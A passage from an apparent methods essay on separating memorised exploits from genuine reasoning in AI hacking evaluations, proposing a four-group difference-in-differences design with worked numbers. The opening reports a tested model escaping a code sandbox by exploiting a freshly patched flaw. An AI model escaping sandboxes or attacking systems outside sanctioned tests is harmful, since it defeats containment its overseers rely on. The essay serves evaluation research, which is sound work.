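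Irregular describes a case even more relevant to one-day vulnerabilities, in which it asked Sol to escape from a sandbox that runs untrusted code. Sol looked through the software's development history and found a fix that developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out that the installed version was still vulnerable and completed the attack five hours after the fix appeared. The next official release, which contained the fix, came out four days later. Sol had seen the patch, but it almost certainly had no exploit to copy.

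This kind of evidence is enough for some decisions. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model that can do this meets the threshold whether or not it also remembers old exploits.

But these tests don't measure what share of a model's success on known CVEs came from reasoning. Measuring that would require knowing how the model would do on the same flaws if it hadn't seen the exploits, and its success rate on different, unknown flaws is a poor estimate.

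Sol's results show how much the substitution could overstate recall. On a later version of FrontierCyber with 226 challenges, Sol solved 34, or 15%, while Astra solved 86. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. If we treated the 15% as Sol's rate without memory, we would attribute about four fifths of its ExploitBench score to recall. But most or all of the gap could exist because agents in FrontierCyber must find their own way to attack each target, usually without a description or patch, and get no partial credit.

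GPT-5.5 showed a similar contrast. It saturated OpenAI's set of publicly available, professional-level hacking challenges, but didn't produce a complete working attack on any of the well-defended programs in OpenAI's zero-day test. Memory of published solutions may have helped with the public challenges, but the zero-day test was also far harder, so we can't tell from the contrast how much memory helped.

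Some private tests measure skills other than writing exploits. SRE-Bench has 262 tasks based on 19 privately developed programs, and OpenAI describes it as free of contamination. The tasks involve working out how a program behaves without its source code, which is useful for writing exploits. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts.

Private tests can also involve recall. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, some FrontierCyber challenges may require finding a new vulnerability, while others may require exploiting a known one in a realistic system. A model could remember an exploit for a known vulnerability. The number of solved challenges therefore doesn't equal the number solved by exploit reasoning, although the zero-days Irregular describes are clear examples of such reasoning.

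A more practical limit is that zero-day tests need expert supervision and a great deal of computing, so many models are likely to have only public benchmark scores. Kang and colleagues, for example, tested two open-weight models on ExploitBench. With a better way of managing long runs, one of them, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, achieved code execution on five of the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited. At least 14 of those 21 flaws date from 2024 or earlier. Judging whether MiMo could attack a new V8 flaw requires knowing how much of its result came from memory, and Astra's zero-days don't help to establish that.

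Zero-day tests also expire. When models discover flaws, OpenAI and Irregular report them to the software's developers, so a flaw that was unknown when Astra was tested may be a known CVE by the time its successor is tested.

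## What would a study that separates recall from reasoning look like?

A study could sort vulnerabilities both by date and by whether a public exploit exists. Researchers who make only one of these comparisons can't separate recall from differences in difficulty, but making both lets them estimate those differences and subtract them. No published study of AI agents' exploits appears to have combined the two.

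### Four groups of vulnerabilities

The researchers divide CVEs into four groups and run the same agent on all of them. The agent gets a description of each flaw but no proof of concept (PoC), and it has no web access.

| | Public exploit | No public exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training cutoff | The model may have trained on the exploit | The model had no exploit to train on |
| After the training cutoff | An exploit exists, but the model cannot have trained on it | The model had no exploit to train on |

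For a CVE to count as "before, public", its exploit must predate the cutoff too. The estimate of recall is then

recall effect = (before, public − before, none) − (after, public − after, none)

where each term is the agent's success rate in that group.

The first bracket is how much better the agent does on older CVEs with public exploits than on older CVEs without them. This difference reflects both recall and everything else that sets CVEs with public exploits apart. The second bracket is the same difference for newer CVEs. The model cannot have memorised those exploits, so this bracket estimates how much easier CVEs with public exploits are for reasons other than recall. If older CVEs are easier in general, that raises both terms in the first bracket and cancels out.

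Web access has to be off, because agents could otherwise look up exploits published after the cutoff, which would enlarge the second bracket and hide recall. The CVEs without a public exploit must still be exploitable, so someone has to confirm this by writing a working exploit for each one and keeping it private.

Economists call this approach difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies it to language models during training, comparing the change in a model's performance on texts it has trained on with the change on texts it hasn't. The method assumes that performance on both groups of texts would have changed similarly without the training, and that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

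### A worked example

Suppose an agent has these success rates, which are invented:

| | Public exploit | No public exploit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| After the cutoff | 50% | 33% | 17 points |

The recall effect is 25 − 17 = 8 percentage points. Under the design's assumptions, the agent would have exploited 52% of the older CVEs with public exploits, instead of 60%, if its model had never seen those exploits. About an eighth of its successes in that group therefore depended on recall. Someone who looked only at the older CVEs might have attributed all 25 points to recall.

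With *n* CVEs in each group and one run per CVE, the standard error of the estimate is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.33 × 0.67) / *n*] = √(0.9386 / *n*)

With 100 CVEs per group, the standard error is 9.7 points, so the 95% interval is about 8 ± 19 points, or −11 to +27. After testing 400 vulnerabilities, researchers still could not tell whether recall accounted for none of the successes or nearly half of them.

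The interval also accounts only for chance variation. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 1.6 points higher on periods before its cutoff than on later ones, with an interval of −5.3 to +8.5. But the periods differed in other ways, and according to the paper, such an interval "cannot bound the causal effect of contamination".

### How many vulnerabilities would it take?

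Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. The version for four groups is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.9386 / *d*²

where *d* is the recall effect to be detected, as a fraction. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists.

| True recall effect | CVEs needed per group | CVEs in total | Chance of detection with 100 per group |
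|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,950 | 11,800 | 8% |
| 8 points | 1,150 | 4,600 | 13% |
| 10 points | 740 | 2,950 | 18% |
| 15 points | 330 | 1,310 | 34% |
| 20 points | 185 | 740 | 54% |

Detecting an 8-point effect therefore requires about three times as many vulnerabilities as CyberGym contains. The design needs such a large sample because the chance variation in all four success rates adds up. Comparing only two of the groups would take about half as many CVEs in each, but would not correct for difficulty.

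About 212 new CVEs appear per day, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026). If roughly 4% gain a public exploit, the share that Householder and colleagues found, about 1,400 of the CVEs from July to early December 2026 would qualify as "after, public" for a model with a June 2026 cutoff. The 8-point study would need most of them, but many would be in commercial products or hardware that testers can't easily set up. A study this soon after a model's cutoff could therefore realistically look only for large effects.

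Researchers who want to show that recall is unimportant should decide beforehand how small an effect counts as negligible, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for a different kind of comparison. If they choose 10 points and the true effect is zero, they would need about 740 CVEs per group for an 80% chance that the upper end of the interval falls below 10 points.

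### A precedent from programming problems

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (later retitled *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*), Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same design on programming problems. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both with September 2021 cutoffs, on 8,116 problems from the competition website Codeforces. Of these, 6,738 came out before the cutoff and 1,378 after it.

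Instead of sorting problems by whether a solution was public, they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. They then fitted the regression

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff

The multiplication lets difficulty and GitHub presence have different effects before and after the cutoff. If GitHub presence helps only because popular problems are easier, it should help equally in both periods.

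For GPT-4, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub presence multiplied the odds of passing a test (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.045 before the cutoff (95% interval 1.039 to 1.051) and by 1.000 after it (0.986 to 1.014). The first figure divided by the second corresponds to the recall effect in the four-group design, and we calculate its interval as about 1.03 to 1.06. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 100 times as many mentions had about 22% higher odds before the cutoff and no advantage after it.

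GPT-3.5 Turbo's results are less clear, at 1.025 before the cutoff and 1.014 after it. Roberts and colleagues describe the change as statistically significant for both models, but the published intervals for GPT-3.5 Turbo give p ≈ 0.2 for the change. An effect may be significant before the cutoff and not after it even if the change itself is not significant.

The regression also treats each test case as a separate trial, and some problems have over 500. All of a problem's test cases run on the same program, so their results are closely related and the intervals are probably too narrow. The GPT-4 result would still hold if its interval were a fair amount wider.

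On Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, neither model solved any of the 70-odd problems from after the cutoff. Without any successes there, researchers can't tell whether the widely copied problems were simply easier. Exploit studies with weak agents would run into the same difficulty.

The same idea could make the four-group design more sensitive. A model is more likely to remember an exploit that many people have copied, so researchers could count the copies and write-ups that existed at the cutoff. Akhoundali and colleagues measure how popular a CVE's exploits are on GitHub, using stars, forks and the number of users involved. Researchers can calculate this measure for past periods, so they could find how popular the exploits were at a particular model's cutoff.

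### When does the subtraction fail?

The formula assumes that, without recall, flaws with public exploits would have the same advantage before and after the cutoff. One reason this may be false is that exploits for recent CVEs have had less time to appear. Some CVEs in the "after, none" group will have a public exploit next year. People exploited the recent CVEs that already have one quickly, perhaps because those flaws were easy. If so, the second bracket would be larger, which would hide recall.

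Researchers could apply the same deadline to old and new CVEs, counting an exploit as public only if it appeared within, say, 90 days of disclosure. They would leave out CVEs disclosed less than 90 days before the cutoff or before they collected the data, because the deadline for those had not yet passed. Older CVEs whose exploits took longer would form a separate group, discussed below.

The flaws that people target and publish exploits for also change over time. Google's KernelCTF rewards have produced many Linux kernel exploits, and GitHub once removed certain exploits but now generally allows them. If people increasingly use AI models to write and publish exploits, the newer flaws with public exploits will tend to be ones that models can exploit easily, which would also hide recall. Researchers can compare flaws of the same type in similar software, and record which exploits a model helped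 to write.

Training cutoffs are blurry, so sorting CVEs by disclosure date puts some in the wrong group. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) found that some models' performance on factual questions drops even before the stated cutoff, probably because their training data cover recent material thinly. Training data may also include discussion of a "new" CVE from years before its disclosure. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) examines flaws that had related discussions or code changes on GitHub more than a year before official disclosure. Leaving out CVEs disclosed within a few months of the cutoff deals with thin coverage, but catching early discussion requires a search for earlier material.

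The CVE date alone can't show when an exploit became available either. Of the 2019 exploits in the Exploit-DB archive that have a CVE number, 13% appeared before the CVE entry, according to *Generating Informative CVE Description From ExploitDB Posts by Extractive Summarization* (2021). In one extreme case the CVE came ten years later. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) sensibly dates the disclosure and the PoC separately, using the earliest date found in any source for each.

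When success rates are high, the estimated recall effect can also depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose the older groups score 95% with a public exploit and 85% without, and the newer groups score 80% and 65%. In percentage points, the recall effect is 10 − 15 = −5, which suggests that memory hurt performance. But a public exploit multiplies the odds of success by 3.4 in the older groups and by 2.2 in the newer ones, which suggests recall. Neither scale is always right, so researchers should choose one before testing and use tasks hard enough to keep the agent's success rate well below 100%.

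### Old vulnerabilities with late exploits

An old CVE whose exploit appeared only after the training cutoff is especially useful, because the model may have trained on the vulnerable code, the patch, the description and years of discussion, but not on the exploit. Researchers can compare such CVEs with equally old ones whose exploits came out before the cutoff. The four-group design can't fully separate the effect of the exploit from that of the discussion around it, because old flaws with public exploits also tend to attract more commentary. In this comparison, the model could have read commentary on both groups.

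CVE-2024-1086 would qualify only for a model whose cutoff fell within the 55-day wait for an exploit. But many waits are far longer. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) covers 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. Of these, 1,337 had their first recorded public exploit after disclosure, with a median delay of 610 days. A quarter of those delays were longer than 1,593 days, or over four years. The two-day median from Householder and colleagues is for CVEs in general, whether or not attackers used the flaws.

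Bonhomme and Dulaunoy stress that a recorded date is only the latest an event could have happened. Some "late" exploits may have been on a blog or forum years earlier, so testers should search for older copies. Missing one would make the effect of recall look smaller. The opposite bias is also likely, since some exploits may have appeared late because the flaws were hard to exploit. The agent would then do worse on the late group even if it remembered nothing. Testing a model with a later cutoff on the same flaws helps check for this.

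### The same vulnerabilities, models with different cutoffs

GPT-5.4's training cutoff is 31 August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol's training data end in February 2026. If an exploit for a CVE first appeared in December 2025, only Sol's training data could include it. Running both models on that CVE keeps the difficulty the same, which no way of grouping different CVEs can do.

Sol is also a stronger model, so it would probably do better on that CVE anyway. To separate ability from exposure, researchers need CVEs whose exploits appeared after both cutoffs. These invented figures show the calculation:

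| When the exploit appeared | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two cutoffs | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| After both cutoffs | 43% | 60% | 17 points |

The newer model scores 17 points higher on CVEs whose exploits neither model can remember. Its lead is 8 points larger on the other CVEs, and those 8 points are the estimate of how much recall adds to its score.

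This version is stronger than the four-group design and needs fewer vulnerabilities. Models tend to get similar results on the same CVE, so comparing them on the same CVEs removes some of the chance variation. If the correlation is 0.5, the value Miller uses in an example, detecting an 8-point effect takes about 580 CVEs per row, or 1,160 in total instead of 4,600. Every CVE has a public exploit, so nobody has to write private ones.

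Two studies of memorised text show why the second row matters. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) also runs the same material through two models, using sentences that one model family had seen more often than the other. Subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels the effect of the sentence's own properties, but only as far as both families respond to them alike. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a closer match, a twin of an existing model trained by the same recipe with some documents replaced. Even there, scientific papers that neither model had trained on were easier for one of them to predict, by nearly twice the effect of training on a paper. Commercial models differ far more than these twins do, so a raw difference between their results does not measure recall.

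Grouping models by training cutoff alone can give meaningless results. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for nine of the benchmarks, no model was old enough to be certainly unexposed. With 69 models, the few unexposed ones were much weaker than the rest, and on a set of school mathematics problems the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how the researchers weighted the questions. They got a stable result only from a benchmark released midway through the range of the models' cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. On that benchmark, exposure raised the odds of a correct answer by about 28%.

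Exploit researchers could compare pairs of models where the one with the later training cutoff is no stronger, such as a small new model and a large old one. If the small model does better only on CVEs whose exploits appeared between the two cutoffs, greater ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) shows how much exposure can matter when the answer is a simple fact. The study tested models with different cutoffs on 208 forecasting questions, some of which had resolved by a given model's cutoff. Every model with enough such questions was more accurate on them than on the rest, by 5 to 26 points. An exploit is much harder to reproduce from memory than the outcome of an event, so we expect a smaller effect for exploits.

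### Removing the description within each group

Researchers can add an ablation to the four-group design and compare the size of its effect across the groups.

The CVE-number test described earlier is the best candidate. It compares runs that supply only the number with runs that supply neither the number nor a description. Adding the number should not help in either of the newer groups. If it does, the test has a flaw, such as a wrong cutoff date or a leak in the network restrictions. A larger gain among older CVEs with public exploits than among older CVEs without them would suggest that the model remembers the attack and not just the description.

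When Pu and colleagues removed the developers' messages from K-REPRO, 29 in 100 outcomes changed. If outcomes changed at the same rate, a study would need about 320 CVEs to detect an 8-point drop within a single group, and about 640 in each group to detect an 8-point difference between two groups' drops.

### Repeated runs and related vulnerabilities

Running each CVE several times gives a more precise success rate. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across CVEs, then by Miller's formula two runs per CVE cut the variance of the estimated rate by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from which CVEs are in the sample.

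Repeats would probably help less with exploits, since agents tend to solve some flaws nearly every time and others almost never. From the 18 outcomes that changed in Pu and colleagues' repeat run, we calculate that variation between runs accounted for about 36% of the variance, so running each CVE four times would cut the total variance by only 27%. The 8-point study would then need about 840 CVEs per group instead of 1,150, but almost three times as many runs. Adding CVEs is usually better than adding repeats, unless setting up each CVE costs far more than running the agent.

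Every CVE should get the same number of runs. Pu and colleagues reran only the CVEs that had failed, until no more succeeded, which raised the overall success rate from 56% to 64%. This is a reasonable way to measure what an agent can eventually do, but it would distort a comparison between groups, because the group with more failures would get more extra attempts.

Results from five runs on one CVE, or from several tasks built from one flaw, are not independent evidence. In KEX-bench, the kernel benchmark by Jang and colleagues, three of the tasks are built from CVE-2024-1085. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on one reading test.

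The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The researchers draw CVEs at random, with replacement, from each group until the sample is as large as the original group. They keep all the runs and tasks for each CVE they draw, calculate the recall effect, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If several CVEs are near-duplicates, such as three similar bugs in one part of the kernel, the researchers should draw them as a single unit. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software for this kind of resampling, paired tests, and power calculations.

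### Checking that the study can detect recall

A study that finds no recall is convincing only if its method can detect recall. Xiao and Cheng tested their method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. They measured the gap between each model's accuracy on the original questions and on paraphrases. Training on the questions raised this gap by 18.7 percentage points, while training on legitimate practice material lowered it by 1.2 points. The test also showed that the method missed models trained on the paraphrases.

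For exploits, researchers could take an open-weight model and a set of CVEs from after its cutoff, choose half of them at random, and train the model further on the public exploits for that half. The random split makes the halves alike on average, so a difference in success between them comes from training on the exploits. The researchers could then check whether the four-group formula finds an effect of about the same size. This training probably leaves a stronger memory of an exploit than a single appearance among trillions of words would, so a design that can't measure this effect should not be trusted to measure a weaker one.

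A false cutoff provides the opposite check. The researchers take only CVEs whose exploits appeared after the real cutoff, pretend the cutoff fell in the middle of that period, and apply the formula. The model can't remember any of these exploits, so the result should be close to zero. A clear effect would mean that something other than recall changes over time.

### Freezing the cutoffs before testing

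Researchers who choose models' cutoff dates after seeing the results can move a few CVEs from one side of a cutoff to the other and change the study's conclusion, even without meaning to. They can prevent this with a cutoff registry, a file that lists each model's exact version, its cutoff date and the source for that date. They publish the registry, or give a dated copy to a third party, before the first run that counts toward the results.

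Arjmandi (2026) did much of this in *Harness or Model?*, a study of coding agents. He froze the registry on 24 June 2026, before any scored run. The latest cutoff among the models was 31 January, and he added 30 days, so only contest problems published after 2 March were eligible. He also warned in the registry about a model with a similar name and a March cutoff. If the provider had silently substituted that model, the problems might not have been new to it.

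To catch such substitutions, Arjmandi's software checked which model the provider was serving before each stage. It also prompted models for their cutoff dates, but DeepSeek V3.2 returned three different dates between July 2023 and July 2024. Researchers should rely on the developer's documentation for cutoff dates.

An early version of the paper called the study pre-registered. The revision corrects this, because the project had only dated files in a private folder and no formal registration. It also lists every change to the plan, which makes the remaining claims easier to trust.

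The registry should include the rules for borderline cases. For instance, Jang and colleagues count a CVE published on the day of a cutoff as older. Zhang and colleagues, who tested agents on Android apps, plotted each public CVE's date against every agent's cutoff and noted that vendors' advisories may have appeared earlier. A similar chart with exploit dates would show which models could have trained on which exploits.

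### What to report

- The frozen cutoff registry, with exact model versions, sources and any later changes
- For each CVE, the dates of the patch, the disclosure and the earliest exploit found, and where the researchers searched
- The number of different CVEs in each group, the number of runs per CVE, and the reasons for leaving any out
- What information the agent received, how the researchers blocked web access, and any lookup found in the transcripts
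- Success rates for all four groups, with refusals and technical failures counted separately
- The recall effect and its 95% interval, calculated by resampling whole CVEs
- The smallest effect the study could reliably detect, and the size that the researchers decided beforehand to treat as negligible
- The results of the false-cutoff test and of any test with deliberately trained models
- The outcome of every run, so that others can sort the CVEs again if a cutoff or an exploit date turns out to be wrong
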